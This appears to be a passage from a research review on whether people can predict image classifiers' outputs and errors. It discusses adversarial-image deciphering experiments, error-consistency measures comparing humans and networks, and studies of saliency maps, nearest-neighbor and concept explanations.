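A simple calculation shows how far elimination alone can take someone. Suppose a person can rule out a share r of random foils and guesses among whatever is left. With n options, including the machine's label, their expected agreement is

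(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (n(1 − r)).

If people can rule out half of the foils, the formula gives 75% with two options and 47% with four. In the experiments, the figures were 74% and 50%. If the foils are chosen so well that people can rule out none, the formula gives 25% with four options, close to the 28.5% that Dujmović and colleagues found. So people may have done well against random foils by recognizing that about half of them were wrong, without knowing which label was right.

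With 48 options the formula gives only 4%, but people scored 10%, so elimination at the same rate for every pattern can't fully explain the result. Part of the difference probably comes from a few patterns that people recognise. One that the machine labels "chainlink fence" does look like a chain-link fence, and it was the only pattern for which most participants gave the machine's label when asked "What is this?"

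Zhou and Firestone had anticipated the problem, so they tried the machine's second choice as a foil. They took the result as evidence that people "can appreciate deeper features" of the patterns than color. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network has over 99% confidence in its first choice, it has almost none in its second, so the second choice isn't necessarily the label people find hardest to reject.

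Firestone objected in turn to the competitive foils, calling the method almost a form of "double-dipping" because the researchers had looked at each pattern, picked labels that seemed to fit it and then found that other people thought so too. He and Zhou had never claimed that people would prefer the machine's label to every other label on the list. He also asked why "basketball" was missing from the foils for "baseball", since people are unlikely to confuse the two by eye. Dujmović and colleagues answered that they had left out closely related objects to avoid favoring their own hypothesis. They agreed that double-dipping was a danger and that their result does not show that agreement with the machine would be near chance if people chose from all 1,000 labels.

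Firestone's objection matters less for whether people can predict a classifier's output than for whether the patterns resemble their labels at all. Someone predicting the output has to consider the labels that fit well along with the ones that don't, and random foils remove most of the difficulty of that task. Zhou and Firestone reasonably defend short lists of labels on the grounds that some real situations supply them. For example, someone guessing how a car will read a tampered speed limit sign has only a few numbers to consider.

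### Other images, other scores

People also agree with the machine far more on some patterns than on others. In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, a conference paper that preceded their longer critique, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) asked people to label ten patterns from a fixed list of ten labels. Agreement ranged from 5% on one pattern to 59% on another.

This could mean that people and networks share an idea of some objects but not others. If so, people who agree with the network about one pattern it labels "tile roof" should also agree about other patterns it gives that label. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with different patterns for the same ten labels. They first asked 100 people which of five patterns looked most and least like each object. New participants then saw either the best patterns or the worst, and in both cases the other answer options were random.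 Agreement with the network was well above the 25% expected from guessing for the best patterns and below 25% for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. For "tile roof", one pattern had produced 75% agreement in the earlier experiment, while another produced about 17%.

In the first version of this experiment, the researchers chose the best and worst patterns themselves. Firestone replied that anyone who looks for undecipherable images will find some, as he and Zhou had predicted, and that the important question is what the method of generating images usually produces. He and Zhou had used the patterns printed in the paper by Nguyen and colleagues, which kept their own preferences out of the selection, though those patterns may not be typical either. The poll keeps the researchers' taste from deciding which patterns are used, but it does not measure how common the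 bad patterns are.

Two further experiments better show how people do when nobody selects the images for their looks. In one, participants labeled four types of image, choosing among ten labels each time, so guessing would give 10% agreement. They agreed with networks trained on ImageNet about 26% of the time. For meaningless images that a network classifies as handwritten digits, agreement fell to 13.5% for regular patterns and 10.4% for static. In the other experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new images of static that networks label with over 99% confidence. Participants saw three at a time and chose the one that matched a given object. They scored no better than chance overall, and no single image scored significantly above chance.

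Firestone accepted that people really performed at chance in this last experiment, and called it the paper's most interesting contribution. His explanation is that human eyes may lack the resolution to pick up what the network uses, in which case the result would be weak evidence about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is generally the main reason. The same method produces some patterns that people can match to a label and others that they can't, and networks also fail after changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose. The reason makes no practical difference to someone trying to foresee an error.

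Zhou and Firestone had also proposed a "knowable noise" conjecture, that people will tend to see a resemblance to the machine's label if the noise is visible, the image fools more than one system and the system recognises ordinary pictures as well as people do. The final experiment by Dujmović and colleagues is relevant to this because it used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. With random foils, people again agreed with the networks more often than chance. With competitive foils, chosen with the help of labels that 20 other people had suggested, agreement fell below chance. So the images do resemble the machine's label, but people can easily name something they resemble more.

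### Whether the same label means the same perception

The 2018 preprint concluded that human intuition is a "far more reliable guide" to machine classification than people had imagined. The published version dropped "far". In his review, Firestone described an even more modest claim, that the images are not totally unrecognizable. He added that Nguyen had written to say that the phrase may have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that Nguyen and colleagues had only said it was *possible* to produce unrecognizable images, and had also remarked that some of their images are recognizable to someone who knows the label. They agreed that the data contradict the claim that every such image is uninterpretable, but disputed the suggestion that people and machines agree because they see alike.

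The critics have the better case on that point. The foils had a strong effect, as one would expect if people noticed a color or a curve and ruled out the labels that didn't match it. People were also much less confident than the networks, whose average confidence in the 2019 experiment was 99.6%. And participants who guessed the machine's answer from 48 labels scored almost exactly the same as those who were asked what the picture was, so the guessers could have simply given their own best answer without knowing how the machine works.

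Zhou and Firestone did not think that people really recognise the images either. As they put it, a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A classifier can't make this distinction because it has to choose a label from its list, and they argue that a forced choice puts people in the same position. This is a good reason to use forced choice, but it also means that agreement shows only that the person and the classifier both found some link between the image and the label. That link may be no more than a shared colour, such as orange.

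More recent work has not settled the matter. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at which the audience saw two altered images that had fooled a model, including a house that the model classified as a road. Given a few classes to choose from, the audience agreed with the model's wrong answers. The paper treats this as a sign that the model's perception is close to ours. But an informal demonstration with two images and a short list of labels has the same weakness as the random foils, and the paper gives no comparison with a different list.

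*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes the opposite view, based on measurements of models rather than people. It estimates how many independent ways an image can vary while a model still confidently puts it in a given class. That number is orders of magnitude higher than the number of ways the natural images that people would put in that class vary. If that is right, most images that a model would label "baseball" probably look nothing like a baseball, and those that people can decipher are exceptions.

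### Being told that the machine was wrong

None of these experiments tested error prediction, whatever explains the agreement. Zhou and Firestone told participants that every picture had caused a surprising answer. According to the blog post, people in the digit experiment who know the machine made a mistake look for what might have caused it, which is different from seeing the picture as the machine does. It is also different from expecting a mistake. The experiments included no pictures that the machine got right, so nobody could raise a false alarm, and d′ can't be calculated.

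Asking people to predict the machine's errors would make sense for the digits and the photographs, but not for the meaningless patterns, since no label on the machine's list is correct for those. An experimenter could mix altered pictures with untouched ones and ask participants which the machine will get wrong. But participants might do well just by spotting the patch of noise, which would not help them predict errors on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

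The answer options also left out the true label. A participant who saw the subway train with a patch in the corner could choose "milk can" or a random foil, but not "subway train". People who would have expected the machine to label it "subway train" had no way to show this, and could still score well by choosing "milk can". Yang and colleagues, who used unaltered photographs, included the true label among the options.

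## From 2020: how far human and machine errors overlap

People who expect a classifier to fail on the pictures they find hard themselves will be right only to the extent that people and classifiers err on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a score for this overlap in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans by measuring error consistency*. They compared sixteen networks with people on the same pictures and concluded that the networks' errors coincided with people's little more often than they would by chance.

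### Agreement beyond chance

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos and colleagues therefore adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree more than they would by luck. It records only whether each observer was right or wrong on each picture. Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, and their error consistency is

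κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ err independently of each other, the expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

A κ of 1 means the two err on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap only as much as they would by chance. A negative κ means they tend to err on different pictures.

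In an invented set of 1,000 pictures, a model gets 100 wrong, people get 60 wrong, and 30 of these errors are shared, compared with the six expected by chance. Both are right on 870 pictures and both wrong on 30, so the observed agreement is 0.9. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.852, so κ is (0.9 − 0.852) ÷ (1 − 0.852), or about 0.32.

Suppose a participant in an error prediction task flags exactly the 60 pictures that people get wrong. They catch 30% of the model's errors, and half of their flags are right. Their d′ is about 1.3, far better than the roughly 0.27 that untrained people achieved with the 2017 question answering model. But the participant's accuracy is 90%, no higher than if they had never predicted an error.

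The participant misses the other 70 errors because people label those pictures correctly. Graded measures of difficulty, such as how long people need to look, might help identify some of these errors, but not those on clear photographs that everyone recognises at once. Someone who judges only by their own difficulty has no reason to expect the model to fail on such photographs.

The relative error rates matter too. Even if all 60 human errors were among the model's 100, κ would be 0.73 and the participant would miss 40 errors. If instead the model made 60 errors and people made 100, with 30 shared, κ would still be 0.32. The participant would catch half of the model's errors, but 70% of the failures they predicted would not occur.

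That reversed case is becoming more realistic. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested models and 19 people on pictures with six artificial distortions, such as a mosaic that replaces each part of a photograph with another picture of similar color. They designed the distortions to be unfamiliar even to models trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blur and noise. The best models matched or outperformed the best people.

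### Sixteen networks

All sixteen networks in the 2020 comparison were convolutional, the standard design for image classifiers at the time, and were trained on ImageNet. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Besides ordinary photographs, the researchers used line drawings, silhouettes and "cue conflict" pictures, in which a program had put the texture of one object onto the shape of another.

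On the cue-conflict pictures, a ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.068 with people, while people had a κ of 0.331 with each other. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080 with people. CORnet-S, whose designers modeled it on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with the ResNet-50. More accurate networks had more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict pictures. On ordinary photographs, more accurate networks were less consistent with people, although only two people labeled the photographs.

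These scores have wide margins of error, and researchers had often reported κ without them, according to Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. In their simulations, even with 400 pictures, the 95% interval spans about 0.2, roughly the gap between people and machines in a later comparison of 52 models. When they resampled the data from that comparison, the overall gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

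Differences in accuracy also explain part of the gap, because κ cannot be high between observers whose accuracies differ greatly. In the silhouette experiment, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. At those accuracies, κ could not exceed 0.56, even if the network erred on every silhouette that the person got wrong. Klein and colleagues note that two people usually differ less in accuracy than a person and a network do, so their κ should be higher for that reason alone.

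When two observers are equally accurate, κ is easier to interpret. Imagine that one observer copies a certain share of the other's answers and responds independently the rest of the time. Klein and colleagues prove that κ equals the share copied. It follows that if a person and a model both have an error rate e, someone who flags their own errors will catch this share of the model's:

κ + (1 − κ)e.

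At an error rate of 10%, a κ of 0.068 corresponds to catching 16% of the ResNet-50's errors, and a κ of 0.331 to catching 40% of another person's. If the scores on these odd pictures carried over to ordinary ones, people's own difficulty with an image would therefore predict another person's mistakes much better than it would predict the ResNet-50's.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) show photographs of cars, cats and bears, with added noise, that all six people labeled correctly and confidently but at most one of five classifiers did. They also estimated the correlation between two observers' underlying confidence in the labels. It was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. A person's doubts about a picture therefore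 help predict whether a network will have difficulty with it, but they are a better predictor of whether other people will.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, asked whether pictures that are hard for machines are also hard for people. They used thirteen classifiers and three sets of crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as bird, cat and ship. They measured how easy each picture was for machines either by a classifier's confidence or by how many of the other classifiers labeled it correctly. Human accuracy was only about 11 percentage points higher on the easiest pictures than on the hardest by the first measure, and about 8 points higher by the second.

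Liu and colleagues contrast these human slopes of 0.11 and 0.08 with a slope of 1.00 for the machines. But the machines' fitted line also has an intercept of zero to fifteen decimal places, which is too exact for a measurement and suggests that the regression compared machine accuracy with itself. The human slopes do not depend on this comparison, so they may still be right.

Careless labeling probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Each set of crowd labels was right for about 82% of pictures, but a majority vote of the three sets was right for 91%. Many of the individual mistakes were therefore probably slips, which have little to do with how difficult a picture is.

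Liu and colleagues got a different result when they sorted the pictures by how hard people found them, measured by labeling time or disagreement between people. Both people and machines did worse on the harder pictures. The two findings are compatible. In the invented example, the model errs on half of the pictures that people get wrong, five times its usual rate, yet people mislabel only 30% of the pictures that the model gets wrong. People therefore have good reason to expect an error when a picture looks hard, but only weak evidence that the model will be right when it looks easy.

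Liu and colleagues also report how often at least one of two labelers is right, so the overlap on real pictures can be calculated. The table shows this overlap for one of their classifiers, which was wrong on 15% of pictures.

| Second labeler | Second labeler's error rate | Share of the classifier's errors caught | Share of flags that are right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 18% | 28% | 23% | 0.105 |
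| Majority of three crowd workers | 9% | 19% | 32% | 0.142 |
| Another classifier | 10% | 51% | 76% | 0.557 |

A picture is flagged when the second labeler gets it wrong. The majority vote catches fewer errors than a single worker because it flags only half as many pictures, but a larger share of its flags are right. The other classifier does far better than either, even though Liu and colleagues picked it because it had the most to add to the first classifier. Any of the remaining classifiers would have caught at least as many of the errors.

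Knowing where other models fail could therefore raise the limit considerably. Geirhos and colleagues found a κ as high as 0.793 between two networks of different designs. Someone with a record of one network's errors on the same or similar pictures would have a good idea of where the other will fail, especially on pictures that every tested model gets wrong. Experience with the model itself could also help, as it did for people who learned that the question answering model tends to name the dominant color.

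### Texture, background and fine detail

Knowing which features a classifier relies on could help people predict its errors on new pictures, including ones that people find easy. Reliance on texture probably explains much of the low κ on the cue-conflict pictures. If a picture has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, a person who goes by shape will say "cat", but a network that relies heavily on texture may label it "elephant". To predict the network's answer, the person has to ignore the shape that makes the picture easy for them.

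Backgrounds can also mislead both people and machines. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) discusses ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken from unusual angles and in unusual places. Convolutional networks that are right on about 70% of ImageNet's pictures are right on only about 30% of ObjectNet's. The paper cites 2021 work by Borji in which cropping each photograph to a box around the object improved the networks' performance by 20–30%. In the paper's own experiments, isolating the object helped people as well as machines, so an unexpected background is a reason to expect errors from both.

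People and networks also differ in how well they cope with blur. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared them on pictures blurred by a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. When the blur was strong but people could still recognise some of the objects, the convolutional networks' κ with people approached zero. Vision-language models, which learn from both images and text, had exceptionally high consistency with people on the same pictures. So to predict whether a model's errors on blurred pictures will resemble human errors, one needs to know what kind of model it is.

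An unusual pose is another visible sign that a classifier may fail, though it seldom stops people from recognising an object. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on synthetic pictures of objects in odd orientations, and accuracy fell by 29.5% on average.

Other differences are invisible in practice. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that shifting a picture by a few pixels could drastically change the output of modern networks. Nobody looking at a single photograph could tell that the model would have got it right if the object had been slightly further left. Even visible cues such as blur only identify groups of pictures with a higher error rate, and people still have to work out which pictures in the group the model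 will get wrong.

### Distortions of equal difficulty

Errors are hard to compare across distortions because the distortions have no common scale. A blur setting of 5 and a contrast setting of 5%, for example, measure different things. If people and models agree more on one set of distorted images than on another, the reason may be that one set is harder.

Xu and colleagues addressed this by grouping distortions according to how much they reduce human accuracy. For each type and strength, they calculated

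(mean accuracy with distortion − mean accuracy without) ÷ standard deviation without,

after putting the accuracies on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. They then sorted the conditions into four groups, from pictures that people recognise about as well as undistorted ones to pictures on which they can only guess. They left the last group out of their ranking of models. When people are guessing, their errors barely agree even with each other's, so low agreement with a model shows nothing about the model.

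Xu and colleagues took pictures and human answers from a public collection, with 14 usable distortions and four participants for each condition, and compared the answers with the outputs of 31 models. For almost all of the models, people were more consistent with each other than with the model. This was true even of mild distortions, which generally lead different people to err on the same pictures. One person's errors on distorted pictures are therefore a better guide to another person's errors than to a model's.

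Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers, a newer design, when the distortion was mild, but transformers were closer when it was severe. Transformers had the least human-like errors under mild distortion, even though they were often highly accurate on the easy pictures. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well people can predict its errors from what they find difficult themselves.

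The ranking deserves some caution. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same collection and found that many differences between models were not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues compare whole families of models, which is safer than comparing individual models, but every comparison still depends on a few people per condition. Their method also equates difficulty only for people. A distortion that lowers people's accuracy by 10 points may lower one network's by 5 and another's by 40, and that mismatch alone can reduce κ.

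Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers give the same wrong label when both are wrong. Under mild distortion, several models agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers suggest that a mildly distorted picture can contain a "false lead" that points people and models to the same wrong answer. A person who misreads such a picture may predict the model's wrong label by giving their own. This works only on pictures that the person also gets wrong, and shared wrong labels became less common as the distortion got worse.

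### Seventeen transforms of ten tools

Whether people base their predictions on what they find difficult themselves is a separate question. In *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared human errors, machine errors and people's expectations of the machine. They altered pictures from ten categories of tools with 17 visual transforms and tested six popular classifiers. They hypothesized that users expect classifiers to succeed and fail in the ways that people do, an expectation Mueller had called "cognitive anthropomorphism".

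None of the transforms substantially impaired human recognition, and the few mistakes people made were mostly between tools with related uses. But almost every transform lowered the performance of nearly every classifier, often catastrophically.

People's expectations of the classifiers matched human errors more closely than they matched the classifiers' actual performance, as one would expect if people judged each picture by how hard it was for them. That strategy would work especially badly here, because hardly anyone gets these pictures wrong, so people would find almost none to flag. If a person makes no errors, κ between that person and any imperfect model is exactly zero.

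People's expectations resembled human performance more than machine performance, but they may still have foreseen some of the classifiers' failures. The transforms were visible, so participants could have suspected that some would cause trouble. On the whole, though, they seem to have expected far less damage than occurred.

Telling people which transforms cause errors might correct this, but the advice could go out of date. Mueller and colleagues found that models did better when their training set included transformed pictures, though they still made mistakes. A user who had learned to distrust the earlier classifier on a transform would then too often expect the retrained one to fail, and would have to relearn which errors remained.

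## From 2020: whether explanations help people predict errors

An explanation that helps someone understand how a classifier works should also help them predict what the classifier will do. Shen and Huang (2020) tested this in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* by asking people to guess the wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. People who saw the photograph and its true label guessed correctly 73% of the time, compared with 63% for people who also saw maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier.

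In earlier work, Grad-CAM maps did not improve people's predictions of the visual question answering model's behavior. Later experiments found that some explanations do help, although several of these experiments tested whether people could check a model's output rather than predict it.

### How the displays are made

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most affected the classifier's score for a particular label. SmoothGrad works backwards from that score to measure how much each pixel affects it, averaging the results over copies of the picture with added noise. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation but stops at a late layer of the network, where each position covers a large area of the picture, so its maps show broad regions. Extremal perturbation searches for the region of a chosen size, such as 20% of the picture, that best preserves the score when the rest is hidden.

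A map could warn of an error by marking something irrelevant or incomplete. Shen and Huang give the example of a restaurant that a classifier labels as a rickshaw, perhaps because its dome looks like a rickshaw's canopy. Someone who saw that the map marked only the dome might suspect that the classifier had not used the rest of the building. But a map that marks the right object is weak evidence that the label will be right. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network may use different features from those people would use, so people who judge a map by whether it looks sensible may just be confirming what they already believe.

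A nearest-neighbor display uses a picture's features, which are the numbers a network computes from the picture before choosing a label. Pictures with similar features tend to get the same label. Glasgow and colleagues used 4,096 features per picture and a standard method, t-SNE, to place their baseball collection on a two-dimensional map, with similar pictures close together. Participants saw the four pictures nearest to the one they were judging. If a soccer photograph has four baseball photographs as neighbors, the classifier may well label it "baseball".

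Other displays choose neighbors only from the class that the model has predicted, which gives away its label.

Prototype displays compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) evaluated two models that classify pictures this way. ProtoPNet learns ten image patches for each of 200 bird species, finds the best match for each patch in a new picture, and adds up the weighted similarity scores for each species. ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the picture contains the patch. A poor match could warn people of an error, but only if the model's similarity scores agree with their own judgments. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06.

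Concept displays show visual elements that recur in images of a class and influence the classifier's score for that class. *ConEx* (2026), for example, shows the ten most influential concepts for each class, with ten typical samples of each concept. Someone who knows which elements matter might expect the classifier to make errors on pictures that lack them.

All of these displays require the model to process the picture first. In some experiments, like Hase and Bansal's, people see explanations for one set of examples and are tested on another, while in others they see an explanation of the picture they are judging.

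### Maps of a mistake

Shen and Huang showed maps of the same photographs that people were judging. They told Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm had misidentified a photograph, gave them the true label, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from five options. The other four were random ImageNet labels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. This tested label prediction but not error prediction, since participants already knew the algorithm was wrong.

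In the first experiment, people with maps scored 73% and people without them scored 81%, but the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. In the second experiment, people with maps scored 63% and people without them scored 73%. This result is more convincing because both conditions used the same 200 photographs, with separate groups of workers.

The researchers sorted the mistakes by their probable cause:

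| Probable cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects of similar appearance | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| Background or setting associated with another class | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| Attention to only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| Choice of another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| Wrong original label | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Scores fell by 18 percentage points both when the classifier confused similar objects and when the researchers attributed its error to the background. Similar objects account for nearly all of the overall loss because they make up more than half of the photographs. The small gains for partial objects and other objects were not statistically significant, but one would expect a map to help in those cases because it can show which part or object the classifier used.

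People probably didn't need a map for many of the similar-looking objects, because they could look at the photograph and choose the option that most resembled it. Someone who knew nothing about the classifier but could rule out 84% of random labels, and guessed among the remaining options, would score 73%. If the maps distracted them from the overall resemblance, so that they could rule out only 77%, they would score 63%.

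Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may have been inaccurate, especially where the classifier failed, or may have been a poor way to present the information. They showed five maps at once: three from extremal perturbation, one from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad. Their result therefore doesn't show that any one of these maps would be harmful on its own.

In Kim and colleagues' output prediction task, participants saw a picture with one map for each of four possible classes and chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that people could not rely on what they knew about the objects. Each study had 50 participants, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

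With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people identified the model's choice 69% of the time when the model was right and 54% when it was wrong. The scores for ImageNet pictures were 48% and 36%. The maps therefore contained some information about the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. But participants were choosing between maps without class names, so their scores don't show whether they could have named the model's incorrect label.

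BagNet produces a map of the evidence for each class, adds up the values in each map and chooses the class with the highest total. This should have made the task easier, because participants only had to find the most strongly colored map. On birds that the model got wrong, they did so just 30% of the time, apparently because the maps for the leading classes looked too similar.

### Learning a rule from maps

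Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people could learn from saliency maps and then predict a model's outputs without them. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs and then predicted which of two labels it would give seven new ones. One group saw no explanations during training, and six groups each saw a different type of saliency map. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out in a picture, made without using the model. The researchers recruited 1,150 people from Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 723.

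Participants could look back at the training pictures during the test. None of the test pictures came with a map.

The study used three tasks. In one, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the photo, because the researchers had trained it on a biased set of photos. In another, a model classified leaves from two plant families that people without training could not easily tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. The table gives the average scores in the final test for four of the eight groups.

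| Pictures | No explanation | Control maps | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the picture significantly improved people's predictions of the husky and wolf model. SmoothGrad and two other methods helped with the leaves. No method significantly helped with the foxes.

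The husky result is good evidence that an explanation can help people foresee errors. Half the model's outputs were wrong, so a score of 84.1% means people predicted at least 68% of the wrong outputs, even if they predicted every correct one. The control group did no better than people without maps, so the benefit did not come just from seeing something extra.

The Grad-CAM maps probably helped people find a rule, since those who had seen them could then apply it to new pictures on their own. People can easily see whether an animal is standing on snow or grass, but they may not think that this matters until a map marks it. People without maps still scored only 63% after 15 examples, and their difficulty seems to have been finding the rule.

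The fox result is less encouraging for anyone trying to predict an ordinary classifier's mistakes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the important features are but not what they are. A map might mark a fox's ears without showing whether the model is using their shape, size or color. When the marked areas of two classes look alike, knowing their location is not enough to predict which class the model will choose.

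To test this idea, the researchers used a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The more similar the marked areas of the two classes were, the less the maps helped. This fits their explanation, but they compared only three tasks, which also differ in their models and in how regular the models' errors are. The usual automatic test of a map measures how much the class score drops when the marked pixels are removed. Good results on that test did not predict how much a map helped people.

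### Neighbors that change what people see

In Glasgow and colleagues' baseball experiment, the control group had only feedback to learn from. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw each picture's four neighbors.

In the last block, people shown neighbors averaged 14.3 correct predictions out of 20, compared with 12.8 for the control group, a statistically significant difference. But always predicting success would have scored 14, so the display mostly helped people reach the score they could have gotten without it.

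The neighbors clearly influenced people's predictions. Participants who saw them did better than the control group when more of the neighbors belonged to the class the classifier would output, and worse when fewer did. The researchers had chosen many pictures whose neighbors belonged to a different class, so seeing the neighbors could mislead participants as well as help them anticipate errors. Participants who saw neighbors were also slightly less confident in their predictions.

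People shown neighbors also became worse at labeling the pictures correctly. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% before they saw neighbors to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two blocks, while the control group's stayed at about 98%. On one picture, 56% of people shown neighbors gave the correct label, compared with 99% of the control group. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started to see the pictures as the classifier did, which they call becoming "mechanomorphized".

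This could explain some of the gain in prediction. If seeing the neighbors leads someone to think a soccer photograph shows baseball, and the classifier makes the same mistake, they can predict its answer by giving their own. In the last block, people with neighbors misread about one more picture in 20 than the control group did and predicted 1.5 more outputs correctly. But the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that people were making the classifier's mistakes, since they may have misread pictures that it labeled correctly. They may also have answered partly about the whole group of pictures on the screen, not just the one they were meant to judge.

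The shift would matter to someone overseeing a classifier, because a display that helps them predict its output by making them repeat its mistakes also makes them worse at noticing when that output is wrong.

### Reading a description before the label

People can also foresee an error by looking at what the model has recorded about a picture before it chooses labels. The system in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018) turns a picture into a caption and ten questions with answers, then chooses labels using only this text. If the text leaves out a horse in the picture, the system will probably leave out the label "horse" too.

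The researchers showed people 1,000 pictures with these descriptions. For each of 80 object classes, people judged whether the system would miss an object, report one that wasn't there, or get it right. They correctly predicted 308 of the 614 misses and 213 of the 588 false detections. About 81% of their predictions of misses were right, compared with 44% for false detections.

People did better than a program trained to predict the same failures, which found 250 missed objects and 180 invented ones, with more false alarms in both cases. But no group saw the pictures without the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the text helped. Using the descriptions also made the system less accurate. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the right labels above the wrong ones, was 56.0%, compared with 61.1% for a system that used the picture directly.

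Recent user studies of concept displays have tested how people understand or rate the explanations, but not whether they can predict errors. In *ConEx*, 58 people saw a highlighted concept and chose the best match for it from five candidates. They also described concepts in one or two words, which tested whether different people understood a concept in the same way. In *LLEXICORP* (2025), people rated concept explanations, and they agreed that the highlighted areas were right in only 61% of responses. People probably need to understand a concept to use it to predict a classifier's output, but understanding it may not be enough.

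*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) argues that researchers should not rely on simple satisfaction questionnaires. Kim and colleagues' results support this. Their participants said they would choose a model without explanations over one with explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, although the explanations had given them only limited help. They also rated their own understanding lower after they learned how they had done.

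The evidence on saliency maps comes largely from convolutional networks and may not carry over to newer models. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) finds that maps of what each part of a picture contributes to the prediction mostly match the predicted object in vision transformers trained as classifiers. In vision-language models that learn to match pictures with text, the maps tend to be inverted, marking the background instead of the object, even though almost all the models tested were more than 88% accurate. Someone who treats a marked background as a sign of error could therefore raise many false alarms with such a model.

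### Checking a label with an explanation

The largest experiments on neighbor displays tested how well people could check a classifier's labels. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people without special training a picture with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a saliency map or the three nearest training pictures from the predicted class. A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third were ordinary photographs with wrong labels, and a third were adversarial images, also with wrong labels.

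| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neighbors helped most with ImageNet's everyday objects, where people could see that a picture did not resemble the examples of its supposed class. On dogs, neighbors and extremal perturbation made people do significantly worse, perhaps because the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. People did about as well with the map of the most noticeable object, which was made without using the classifier, as they did with Grad-CAM.

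Whether an explanation helped depended on the mix of pictures. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have scored 67%, more than any group scored on dogs. When the researchers reweighted the results for ordinary photographs to match how often each kind of case occurs in practice, the group shown neighbors did best on dogs, at 82.9%. A program that accepted labels above a confidence threshold scored 81.1%. Heatmaps also improved checking on ordinary ImageNet photographs by up to four points over confidence alone.

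In a smaller test with 11 machine learning researchers, the six who used neighbors also did better, averaging 76.7% compared with 68.0% for the five who used Grad-CAM. With so few people, the difference may not be reliable.

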